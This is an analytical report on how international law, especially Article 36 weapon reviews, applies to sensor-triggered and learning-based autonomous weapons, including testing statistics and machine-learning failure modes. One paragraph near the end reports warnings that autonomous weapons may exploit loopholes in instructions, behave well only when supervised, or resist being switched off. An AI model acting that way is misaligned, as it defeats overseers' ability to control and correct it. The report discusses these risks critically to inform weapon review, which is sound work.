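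Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, treats this as a question of performance. By SIPRI's account, he holds that a weapon needs no direct supervision if its users can predict that it will accurately judge, in the circumstances, whether someone is an active combatant who is not out of the fight. Wood's comparison with what a human combatant could recognise in a similar situation also supports judging a weapon by its performance. Brehm calls such hopes "imaginary techno-fixes" because they rely on an unspecified future machine. That is a fair objection to fielding a weapon now on the grounds that a later one might perform well enough, but it does not show that no machine could ever meet this standard.

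Her other objection would remain even if a machine made no mistakes. The law permits an attack on a lawful target but does not require it, and a soldier may decide to let an enemy go. A weapon that fires at every match prevents anyone from making that decision about an individual. People who care mainly about the number of wrongful deaths will probably find this less troubling than people who think somebody should have to decide on each killing.

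### Delegating a legal assessment or preparing one

The ICRC allows machines to carry out technical tasks but reserves for people the determination that an attack is lawful. Sari doubts that anyone can separate the two. A weapon that compares an image with its target profile and finds the match good enough performs a technical task, but also does part of what Article 57 requires. When it holds fire because the match is too weak, it gives effect to the presumption of civilian status. On this view, it matters whether a reasonable commander would have accepted the match threshold, not whether a person or a machine applied it.

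States have not settled the point. In 2019 the CCW's expert group agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, but SIPRI notes that this leaves open how far they may rely on machines in meeting it. The group's draft text of June 2026 calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this could require a person to make the whole assessment or only to answer for it.

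Sari limits what commanders may delegate. If a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. But if the military disadvantage of involving a person would far outweigh the added protection, and the machine could verify well enough, Sari would allow people to delegate all four elements. That is much more delegation than in the valley example, where people decided before launch that launchers were lawful targets.

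For launchers, the choice between "delegated" and "prepared" may matter little in practice. People have already answered nearly all the legal questions, and the machine has to recognise an object. An error could still kill the driver of the pipe lorry, but testers can measure how well the machine recognises launchers. With a requisitioned lorry or a soldier who may be surrendering, the legal question arises only once the weapon is overhead. If no person is watching, either the machine has to decide it or the weapon fires with the question undecided.

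## What Article 36 reviews ask, and what they asked of these weapons

The duty to verify targets begins when somebody plans an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies years earlier. It requires a government that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international law that binds it. Engineers can often still change a weapon's target profile at that stage, so it is a good time to ask what besides the intended targets will match it. Governments have published a fair amount about how they conduct these reviews but usually keep the findings confidential.

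### What starts a review

Article 36 covers new means and methods of warfare as well as new weapons, from the first studies until a state brings them into service. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the ICRC treats a weapon as new if a state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. The ICRC says a state should also review an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, or after joining a treaty that may affect its legality. A state that joined the Mine Ban Convention, for instance, needed to review the tilt-rod mines it already had in store.

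Reviewers have to examine the sensor as well. Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland expect reviews of a missile system to consider its targeting sensor. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) defines a "means" of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that suggests targets. A "method" is a general way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude.

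Buchan thinks a weapon needs a fresh review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not qualify, but a new fuze surely would, even if the rest of the weapon stays the same. Fitting a tilt rod to the TMRP-6 mine makes it far easier for someone on foot to set off, so a reviewer who had examined only the pressure version would have missed the more dangerous one. Britain promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, which would include the laser seeker it added to Brimstone.

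A state that makes its own weapons should start its review at the design stage and finish before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it agrees to the purchase, and the ICRC says the buyer cannot simply rely on the seller's legal view or on another government's review. A government that wants to buy Harpy must therefore determine for itself which radars will trigger the weapon.

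### Who conducts it

Article 36 lets each state decide who conducts the review. It can be a committee or a single official. Buchan accepts that even a battlefield commander could do it with a legal adviser, though probably not for a weapon with complicated software. The ICRC recommends that lawyers work with military, medical, technical and environmental experts.

For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) asked nine governments how they organise their reviews. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin 2015) had earlier described Sweden's system. The arrangements differ in how binding a review's finding is and who may read it.

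| Country | Who reviews | Force of the finding | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A committee of six permanent members from the defence ministry, including a doctor | Advisory, but usually followed | Officials who need to know |
| Germany | A steering group led by the defence ministry's lawyers | Binding unless overruled | Settled case by case under German law |
| Netherlands | A working group, then a commission, then the defence minister | The minister's decision binds the armed forces | Government employees who need to know |
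| Sweden | An independent delegation chosen by the government | Not legally binding | Anyone may request decisions and unclassified documents |

The ICRC finds it hard to see how a state could justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable finding, whatever the finding's formal status. If the reviewers conclude that international law prohibits the weapon, a state that buys it anyway is planning to break the law.

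### The order of questions

Reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule already bans or restricts the weapon. The answer depends on which treaties their state has joined. A party to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty would have to reject the CBU-105 at this stage, but could continue reviewing SMArt 155, which meets the treaty's five conditions for exclusion. An American reviewer could continue with either weapon because the United States has not joined the treaty.

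If no specific rule settles the matter, reviewers apply general ones. They ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by weighing the injuries it inflicts against its military purpose. The answer depends more on the warhead than on the sensor, since a mine's blast injures a soldier in the same way however well the fuze distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Reviewers also ask whether the weapon would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

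The target profile matters most when reviewers ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC tells them to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and the risk it poses to civilians after it has served its military purpose. For an anti-vehicle mine, that risk includes a returning farmer driving a tractor over it.

Other rules depend on the circumstances of each attack. A reviewer cannot know whether the civilian harm from a future strike will be excessive, but can see that a certain kind of weapon will make it hard for commanders to comply, and can attach conditions. The ICRC's example is a weapon with a very wide blast, which may be difficult to use lawfully against a target in a town. A weapon with a target profile that matches most lorries seems to need conditions too.

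Where no other rule covers a weapon, the ICRC also wants reviewers to consider the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". These phrases come from the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on war since 1899. Buchan doubts that states accept them as a separate test, and the United States has said that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. This disagreement could matter a great deal for a weapon that targets people, though it matters little for one that targets radars.

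### Normal or expected use

Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use. A state does not have to foresee every possible misuse because, as the ICRC's commentary on the protocol points out, someone could misuse almost any weapon.

The words "some or all circumstances" allow reviewers to do more than approve or reject a weapon outright. If no use of the weapon would be lawful, the state has to give it up. If its use would be unlawful only in some situations, reviewers can approve it with limits, which the armed forces should then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Reviewers can also demand a design change.

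Moyes imagines a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. An army that expects to use it against tanks in an empty desert could approve it on condition that nobody fires it near a road open to civilians. If an army expects to use the same weapon around towns, it would have to reject the weapon or get the engineers to narrow the target profile.

Standards differ on how much lawful use a weapon must allow. Germany looks for "a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios". Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, describes a lower standard, which requires that armed forces be able to use the weapon lawfully in at least certain circumstances. The ICRC's test for weapons that are indiscriminate by nature is stricter, since it covers all normal or expected circumstances of use.

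These standards differ less than they seem to, because a condition on a weapon's use changes how a state expects to use it. Once the army restricts the heat-seeking weapon to the desert, it expects to use it only there, and the weapon might pass even the ICRC's test. The approval then depends almost entirely on that condition. If commanders never hear of it, or drop it when the war moves into the towns, the review will not have protected anyone.

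Mines show how hard it can be to separate misuse from expected use. An army that abandons a minefield without fencing or recording it may well be breaking the rules. But armies have done this so often that a reviewer who excluded it as misuse would ignore much of the harm that mines do.

### Who is bound, and who actually reviews

Article 36 binds the parties to Additional Protocol I. Jevglevskaja counts 174 of them. Non-parties include the makers of several weapons described above. Israel produces Harpy and the SPICE-250, Turkey the Kargu-2, and the United States the Sensor Fuzed Weapon and SADARM.

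The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. It has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, so it does not consider itself bound by the rule. A 1979 US Army regulation already included mines among the weapons to review. US policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general, so a sensor built into a munition should come under review, while separate software that proposes targets might not. Israel also reviews weapons and praises the practice, but does not say the law requires it.

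Reviews under a government's own policy may be as careful as those under a treaty, but the government can change that policy without breaking an international obligation.

The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons, because states may not use illegal weapons and so need to find out which ones are illegal. Buchan is less sure that customary law requires everything in Article 36, since few states visibly comply and the two states outside the treaty that conduct reviews avoid calling them a duty. But Buchan thinks the general obligation to ensure respect for IHL requires some review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. This duty would be narrower than Article 36, which also applies while a state is still studying or developing the weapon.

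The most recent original count appears to be Jevglevskaja's, which found at least 20 states with review processes. In 2006 the ICRC had confirmation from nine. Buchan still cites a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20. Jevglevskaja's 20 include the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the protocol. The other 18 are about one in ten of its parties.

Even that number may be too high. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, but Russia, Italy and Finland are on the list because they told other governments in the CCW talks that they comply. The number may also be too low, because some states may conduct reviews without having told anyone. Others probably rely on reviews by the countries that sell them weapons, which the ICRC says is not permitted. India has been sceptical of these reviews in general, and China and Brazil have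 doubted their value for autonomous weapons.

### The evidence a reviewer needs

Backstrom and Henderson (2012), in *New capabilities in warfare*, explain that a weapon that recognises its own targets is much harder to review than a sword. A lawyer can review a sword by looking at it, but reviewing such a weapon requires understanding how engineers designed and tested it and how soldiers will use it.

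A weapon's specification may be wrong, its design may not meet the specification, or the factory may turn out a bad batch. Backstrom and Henderson illustrate a wrong specification with an anti-vehicle mine set to fire at 150 kg, which a runner can set off. Such a mine may pass every factory test, so a reviewer would find the problem only by asking what besides a vehicle presses down that hard.

Reviewers also need to know how reliable the recognition is, and how confident the testers are in their estimate. Backstrom and Henderson define reliability as the probability of correct functioning over a specified life, at a given level of confidence. They warn that cutting the number of tests to fit the budget may produce misleading results.

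A made-up trial shows why. Testers drive 30 civilian lorries past a sensor, and it matches none of them. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. To show that the rate is below 2 per cent, the testers would need about 150 lorries with no false matches. To show that it is below one in 2,000, roughly the rate needed for 99 per cent of strikes to be correct on the busy road in the earlier example, they would need almost 6,000. Even then, the lorries would have to be a fair sample of the ones the weapon will encounter, so 6,000 passes by the same model would not be enough.

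If a state cannot afford enough tests, Backstrom and Henderson recommend restricting what the armed forces may use the weapon for until experience in the field makes up for the missing tests. One way to gain that experience is to have an operator approve each shot for a while, then compare the weapon's matches with what was really there. That seems sensible, but it only works for weapons that can delay firing until the operator responds, which excludes mines and submunitions with a few seconds left to fall.

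They also note that "reliable" has traditionally meant that a munition explodes when it should. A 95 per cent rate might be acceptable for that. For a weapon that selects targets, they equate the same figure with firing at an unlawful target one time in twenty, and ask whether anyone would accept it. To answer that, a reviewer would need to know whether the weapon fires at one in twenty of the civilian lorries it detects, or whether one in twenty of its shots is at an unlawful target. These rates can be very different, as in the busy road example.

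The intended setting affects how uncertain the sensor's measurements are. Backstrom and Henderson imagine a rule that a weapon may fire only with 95 per cent confidence in a match. If the measurements are uncertain by one percentage point, the weapon needs a match of at least 96 per cent. If they are uncertain by ten points, as they might be in other conditions, no match is good enough. The weapon could then point out a possible target to an operator, but should not fire by itself.

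Laboratory results may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the battlefield. A US defence advisory board found in 2008 that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable with real data. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but most of the weapons discussed here date from that period or earlier.

In 2012 Backstrom and Henderson knew of no weapon that checked for civilians near its target before firing. A mine might distinguish an army lorry from a car and still explode under the lorry as the car drew alongside. They did not think this made such weapons illegal, but it restricts where an army should use them. A reviewer who asked only whether a weapon identified its target correctly would not have known to impose that restriction.

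This information can be hard to get. Armed forces classify the details of a weapon's performance, sometimes so strictly that the reviewing lawyer is not allowed to see them. A manufacturer may refuse to explain its software to a foreign buyer. Backstrom and Henderson suggest that lawyers should tell the engineers early on what the law requires, in testable terms. An engineer with the right clearance could then report how often the sensor matched a bus to the target profile without disclosing the profile itself.

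### The record for sensor-triggered weapons

Sweden, Germany, Britain and the United States all have review procedures and have developed sensor-triggered weapons. Most of what their reviewers asked about those weapons is not public.

Sweden's review delegation has existed since 1974, and Swedish agencies must report all their weapon projects to it, so they presumably reported BONUS. The delegation handles about two or three weapons a year and can press the responsible agency to modify a design or limit its use. Boulanin mentions BONUS as an example of a weapon that detects a target and fires by itself, but does not report any review finding on it. Swedish law gives the public access to unclassified official documents, so someone could request a finding.

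Germany's steering group was probably set up too late to review SMArt 155. Boulanin dates the group to March 2005, and Boulanin and Verbruggen to March 2015, but a US memo already gave a price for the shell in 2002. Any earlier German review used a different format. Today the steering group would receive a full technical description, including the weapon's reliability and the risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. Ideally, those risks would include the possibility that the shell could strike vans with warm engines.

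For Britain, the obvious question is how reviewers assessed Brimstone's original mode, in which the missile searches a programmed area for vehicles. The later requirement for an operator in the loop looks like a condition a review might impose, but it could equally have come from commanders or ministers. Norway and Australia were among the nine states that had confirmed their review procedures to the ICRC by 2006. Australia's 2024 guide lets reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful", subject to considerations about how forces use it, but this wording is not a finding about any particular weapon.

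Outsiders may learn little even from a published review result, as an American example shows. The Defense Department's science advisers reported that the Active Denial System, a beam that heats the skin to drive people away, had passed its legal and treaty reviews. The beam is not a sensor-triggered weapon, but their statement gives no reasons or conditions. A reader could not learn from a similar statement about the Sensor Fuzed Weapon how its 40 warheads respond to a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

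The published descriptions of national procedures cannot show whether reviewers ever asked for a false-match rate. The reviews may still have taken place, and a government may have released one.

Governments have been more open about anti-vehicle mines because the Mine Ban Convention obliged them to decide which of their mines to destroy. Italy and Germany reached different conclusions about the MIFF, and Canada's forces decided that tilt-rod mines were banned. These decisions addressed the first question in a review, whether a treaty already prohibits the weapon, though it is unclear whether an Article 36 body was involved. They concerned people on foot, not how well a mine's fuze could distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's.

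Boulanin reports that because such weapons have only rudimentary target recognition, people generally consider them lawful only in certain circumstances, usually in simple, uncluttered places where civilians are unlikely to be. A reviewer could plausibly impose this condition, but Boulanin takes it from the ICRC, and this does not show whether any state wrote it into an approval.

### Whether reviews change anything

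There are obvious arguments against relying on these reviews. Boulanin points out that they are national procedures with no international oversight or common standards. Most take place inside the defence ministry that wants the weapon. Buchan adds that secrecy leads outsiders to doubt whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all. The reviews also seldom seem to stop a weapon. Germany itself says that legal grounds alone can settle a review in only a few cases, such as when a treaty bans the weapon outright.

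Defenders reply that the number of rejections doesn't capture most of the reviews' effect. Dutch reviewers warn the requesting office early if the answer is likely to be no, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else, and the weapon may never be recorded as rejected. The Netherlands has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and the conditions bind all of its armed forces. Belgian reviewers used studies of how non-lethal projectiles affect the body to recommend safe firing distances.

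This reply is fairly convincing about reviews in general. The Dutch record in particular is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers approve everything. The reply is weaker for sensor-triggered weapons, because nearly all the conditions are unpublished and the kind of condition matters a great deal. A soldier can judge a safe distance for a projectile while aiming, but to follow a condition such as "Do not use where civilian vehicles are likely", a commander has to predict the traffic over a whole search area, or for the life of a minefield.

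Changes to a weapon's design are more dependable than limits on its use. Once an army has taken the tilt rods off its mines, people on foot are safe from them even if the soldier who laid the mines never read the operating procedures. Reviewers who start early can ask for design changes while they are still cheap to make. If reviewers first see the weapon when it is ready to buy, they may be able to recommend little besides a limit on its use.

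Publishing more would let outsiders judge how often reviewers achieve either. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to share their procedures with one another, but not their findings. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a published target profile would help an enemy avoid matching it. A list of the civilian vehicles used in testing would give away less, and would show whether the tests included vehicles such as buses.

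## Reviewing a weapon whose target profile was learned from data

A published list of test vehicles would be especially useful for a weapon with learned target recognition. If a mine's fuze fires at 150 kg, a reviewer can use that number alone to work out much of what will set it off. A profile fitted to training data contains no such number, so the reviewer has to infer what will trigger the weapon from its responses to the test objects.

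### Why nobody can read the profile

To build a learned profile, engineers collect images and label each one, for example as "launcher" or "lorry". The recognition program uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image into a score for each label. When a score is wrong, a training procedure changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the program gives most of the training images the right label, and its weights have become the target profile.

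Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, describe models with millions or billions of these weights. An engineer can print them all but can't tell from the printout whether the weapon will fire at a milk tanker, because a single weight rarely corresponds to anything as simple as height or heat.

Pressure fuzes also let testers draw conclusions about many objects they haven't tried, because a mine that stays inert under 140 kg should also stay inert under anything lighter. A learned profile has no single scale, like weight, for ranking objects. A program that ignores a white van and a green van will probably ignore a grey one, but it might identify a white van with a ladder on the roof as a target.

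Buchan worries that a weapon could distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests though nobody could explain why. Its compliance with the law might then be "more luck than judgement". This seems too strong if the tests are extensive and varied. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and their patients' recoveries were not luck. But an explanation helps people predict what will happen in new conditions much better than a record of past successes does.

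The ICRC holds that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon works. This standard is more workable if it means knowing which kinds of object will trigger the weapon, in which conditions and how often. No learned profile would meet it if the reviewer had to account for every weight in the model.

### What a learned profile could do better

A camera can pick up details of a lorry or tractor that a mine's sensors miss, such as the shape of the cab, the wheels, and whether there is a gun on top. Software trained on many examples can combine these details in ways that an engineer would struggle to write down as limits on height and width.

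The difference could save many lives. In the busy road example, the searching weapon hit four of the 200 lorries, while a mine that fired under anything heavy could have exploded under any of them. Engineers can also include buses, ambulances and farm vehicles in the training images, so the program learns what to ignore as well as what to match.

Software also has practical advantages. Testers can replay thousands of recorded images through a new version without driving lorries past a sensor. Every copy has the same weights, whereas mine fuzes vary between batches and change with age. If the program mistakes a common type of bus for a target, engineers can correct it in weapons they have not yet launched, which is not possible for a mine already in the ground.

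These advantages are greatest for tanks and launchers, which differ visibly from civilian vehicles. Requisitioned lorries remain as hard to tell from civilian ones as before. An army can also use learned recognition to attack more kinds of target, and if it trains the program to match lorries, civilians may be no safer than they were with a crude sensor.

### Learning the wrong thing

A program may learn from the background of a picture instead of the vehicle in it. If most of the launcher pictures come from a desert test range and most of the lorry pictures from wooded roads, the program may learn to treat sand as a sign of a launcher.

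In a 2016 experiment, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues showed how easily people miss this kind of mistake. They deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. They then showed its answers on ten test images, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the program. After seeing which parts of each image had determined the answer, only three still did. Reviewers can therefore examine which features a learned profile relies on, though the methods for doing so work best when the incidental feature is as obvious as snow.

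Ordinary testing can miss the problem. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of randomly splitting a dataset into one part for training and another for testing. If the launchers in both parts stand on sand, a program that has learned to recognize the sand will score well on both. A more demanding test uses images from a place, season and camera that are absent from the training data.

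Armed forces may not have enough suitable training images. They can photograph their own lorries as often as they like, but may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher. Buchan points out that training data may be incomplete, biased or synthetic (generated by a computer). Synthetic images can show a launcher from every angle and in any weather, but a program trained on them may learn quirks of the simulation that are absent from real photographs.

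### When conditions change

A change of viewpoint alone can cause failure. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. It had worked well on sensor images of a single missile taken from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time. A current program might handle the new angle easily, but a reviewer would need results from that angle to know.

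Conditions also change during a war. Colijn and Podar use "degradation" to mean the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes and nobody retrains the program. One of their examples is a change of military uniform. On a road, the change might be snow, burnt-out vehicles on the verge, or fleeing civilians with mattresses tied to their car roofs.

Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. A reviewer could turn these results into a checklist for commanders, which works for conditions that a commander can observe. A rule against using a weapon where vehicles look different from those in the training data is harder to follow, because the commander has probably never seen that data.

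### Scores that overstate accuracy

The Air Force program's confidence scores also implied that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers call a program calibrated when its scores match its accuracy, so that nine out of ten answers given with 90 per cent confidence are correct.

Programs can fail it for several reasons. One is that many divide their confidence among a fixed set of labels. If the only labels are tank, launcher and lorry, the program has to classify a combine harvester as one of the three. It may give the harvester a high score as a launcher only because it looks even less like a tank or a lorry.

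Even a well-calibrated score can mislead when the mix of vehicles changes. Suppose half the vehicles in a test are armoured and half are lorries. Of the vehicles with a certain score, 90 per cent are armoured. On the busy road there are 20 lorries for every armoured vehicle. If the program responds to each type as it did in the test, only about 31 per cent of the vehicles with that score will be armoured. A commander who sets the match threshold at "90 per cent confidence" could therefore be accepting a weapon that mistakes lorries for armoured vehicles more often than it identifies armoured vehicles correctly.

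### Deliberate deception

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, which fool people as well as machines. Learned recognition can also fail in ways that a person would not expect. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts how engineers trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it for several days. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded, some by turning somersaults and two by hiding under a cardboard box.

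Those Marines caused false negatives, which would have endangered the system's owners rather than civilians. Buchan gives an example of a false positive, in which someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. Few armies would have a reason to do this, though an army might want its enemy to waste weapons or be blamed for killing children.

A more common danger probably comes from trying to defeat disguises. If an enemy makes its launchers look like delivery lorries, engineers may retrain the program on pictures of disguised launchers. The new profile will match more of these launchers, but it may also match more real delivery lorries. An army that disguises its vehicles this way therefore increases the risk to civilians, even if the other side's engineers do good work.

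Deception also makes an average error rate less informative. Testers can estimate how often it snows and include the right share of snowy days, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails most often and create them. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Colijn and Podar go much further, warning that autonomous weapons may exploit loopholes in their instructions, behave well only under supervision, or resist being switched off. They illustrate this with invented scenarios, not test results. Most of the scenarios involve systems that plan their own actions towards a goal, and seem less relevant to a bomb whose software only compares images with a profile. In one that applies more widely, a system told to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks building sites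 and fireworks. Its designers have used noise as a proxy for the enemy, much as a mine's designers use weight.

### What a clean test result proves

The earlier figures for trials without a false match come from a short formula. If a profile wrongly matches each civilian lorry with probability q, and the results for n lorries are independent, the chance of seeing no false matches is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

When a test on n lorries produces no false matches, the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-match rate is the highest rate that would still give such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time. For large n, this is about 3/n, so the bound is about 1 per cent after 300 lorries without a false match and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single false match among the 3,000 raises it to about 0.16 per cent.

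The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, and the count must include only independent trials. Ten minutes of video at 25 frames a second contains 15,000 images, but if they all show the same lorry, they test the weapon on only one lorry. The table gives invented examples of tests that produced no false matches.

| What passed the sensor | What the result supports at 95 per cent confidence |
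|---|---|
| 3,000 lorries, chosen at random from those the weapon will meet | A false-match rate below about 0.1% |
| 3,000 lorries, divided equally among 12 combinations of terrain, season and sensor angle | A rate below about 1.2% in each combination |
| 3,000 passes by 20 randomly chosen models of lorry, 150 passes each | A low rate for those 20 models, but up to 14% of all models could still trigger the weapon every time |
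| 3,000 lorries, all in summer | No bound for winter |

Testing many versions of a program and reporting only the best result can make that version look more accurate than it is. Suppose engineers produce 20 versions, each of which wrongly matches 1 per cent of lorries, and test each on 300 lorries. Any one version has about a 5 per cent chance of making no false matches. If their errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will make none. A reviewer who sees only that version's result will wrongly think it is better than the others. In practice, versions of the same program tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers this chance but does not remove the problem. One remedy is for testers to keep a set of images that the engineers never see, and to replace it after use.

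Colijn and Podar object that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". Older weapons had the same problem, since manufacturers rated mines by stationary weight before researchers measured how hard a runner's foot presses down. But those measurements applied to every pressure fuze, existing or future. If testers discover that one learned profile matches lorries carrying pipes, they have to repeat the test for every other profile, and again after each retraining.

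Buchan would put the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a weapon is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to limit the weapon to defensive use, allow it only in stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control throughout its deployment. If no such condition is technically possible or adequate, they may have to reject the weapon.

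### When retraining calls for a new review

Wood and Hamilton explain why armed forces will want to retrain these weapons often: a model benefits from current data about the war. But testing a version may take longer than developing the next one. If testers can try 500 lorries a week, a clean test of 3,000 takes six weeks. If a new version arrives every week, they will never finish testing one before the next arrives.

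Reviewers also cannot add up the results from successive versions, because even small changes to the data or the training process can significantly alter how a model behaves. After engineers retrain a model to recognise launchers under tarpaulins, it may start matching covered hay wagons, even though none of the changes seemed to involve hay wagons.

Buchan's rule is that only a material change calls for another review, so reviewers have to judge each case. One of his examples is software that defends a state's own computer networks until its owners modify it to attack an enemy's. Some states and scholars instead want review to continue throughout a weapon's life. Australia says in its guide that it will extend the review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and service.

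Under the ICRC's more specific test, a state must carry out a new review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Retraining the recognition program will nearly always do this to some extent, but correcting the navigation software may not.

Buchan's approach avoids endless reviews of trivial changes, but with learned recognition it is hard to tell whether a change is trivial without testing it. It might therefore help to separate the tests from the legal review. Testers would check every new version against a large set of recorded images, and lawyers would review the weapon again if its errors exceeded agreed limits or appeared on new kinds of object. Testers should compare each version with the one the lawyers approved. If they compared it only with the previous version, ten updates that each added 0.2 percentage points to the false-match rate could raise it from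 2 to 4 per cent without any single comparison showing a large change.

Moving a weapon to a new environment can matter as much for its review as retraining it. If an army takes a weapon from the desert to farmland, its expected use changes even though its model's weights stay the same. Britain's promise of a further review after any change in "use or capability" covers this case, but a rule triggered only by software updates would not.

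### Weapons that keep learning in the field

If learning happens between missions, as Rafael describes for the SPICE-250, testers can examine each version before launch. They could not do so if a weapon changed its own target profile while searching.

The ICRC concludes that a weapon whose functioning can change after an attack begins would likely be indiscriminate by nature, because its user could not foresee when it would apply force. The weapon might no longer match the reviewed version when it fired.

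Lundgren and Wood (2026) similarly conclude in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, in practice, systems which learn in real time and can alter their own program "almost certainly cannot" undergo the testing that would make them permissible to field. They don't reject autonomous weapons in general on this basis, and they argue that definitions of such weapons should not require this kind of learning, since that would settle much of the debate in advance. Harpy, for instance, selects its own targets but uses a signature library that people load before launch.

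Buchan is less categorical. He accepts that a weapon that keeps learning may behave in ways its training and testing did not reveal, and that some of this behaviour may break the law. He would again impose strict conditions, and reject the weapon if they were not enough.

In principle, designers could let a weapon learn without letting it attack anything new. The weapon would fire only if an object matched both the fixed profile that reviewers had approved and the profile that was still changing, so learning could remove triggers but never add any. The weapon would miss more targets, and an enemy might find ways to teach it to ignore their tanks. It would also lose the ability to recognise things nobody had prepared for, which is much of the appeal of learning in the field.

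### Putting reviewers in the factory

Wood and Hamilton want the United States and other NATO countries to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where they would comment on designs at the company's request. Review would then run alongside development. If review starts only when a weapon is ready for use, fixing a defect may mean reworking every version built on top of the faulty one.

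This should help with problems that a lawyer can spot early. An adviser who learned that all the launcher pictures came from one desert range could ask for pictures from other places before training began. The proposal would do less to shorten the final tests, because demonstrating a false-match rate below 0.1 per cent would still take about 3,000 trials without a false match. Wood and Hamilton call their proposal "no silver bullet" and accept that cutting bureaucracy cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing these systems quickly.

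An adviser who has spent two years helping to shape a weapon may find it hard to recommend rejecting it, and a company with something to hide does not have to ask for advice. Both problems are manageable if a separate body makes the final decision and has its own test data.

In Buchan's account, the ordinary legal review can also be done in stages. Reviewers can examine a weapon fairly lightly while a state is studying it, more intensively during development, and perhaps briefly before it enters service if the earlier findings were favourable. For a weapon with learned recognition, a brief final review makes sense only if nobody has retrained the weapon since the intensive review.

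### National rules

In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI throughout defence, from planning a system to using and maintaining it. Britain's ethical principles for military AI call for systems to be reliable and for the relevant people to understand them appropriately. This standard is more flexible than the ICRC's, and it leaves a project's staff to decide how many lorries, in how many kinds of weather, are enough to meet it.

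Rules that depend on the word "autonomous" can leave larger gaps. In 2017 British military doctrine reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood criticise that definition as unhelpfully narrow. The definition, which Britain has since softened, would have excluded Brimstone's original self-searching mode.

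The US uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so its rules can apply whether or not the weapon uses AI. Wood and Hamilton distinguish three processes. A legal review, which US policy has required since 1974, considers whether forces could use a weapon lawfully. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do. In the third process, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023.

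The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It requires further testing if the way a system operates changes, for example through machine learning. Officials review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary of defense can waive either review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense also found that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits on developing these weapons.

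Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Outsiders have little evidence of how well the directive works. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed very little about how it has applied it or which weapons have gone through the review.

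On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The previous version could have stayed in force for up to ten years, so an annual review should help the policy keep up with the technology. But revising the policy does not test any particular weapon, which engineers may have retrained many times between revisions.

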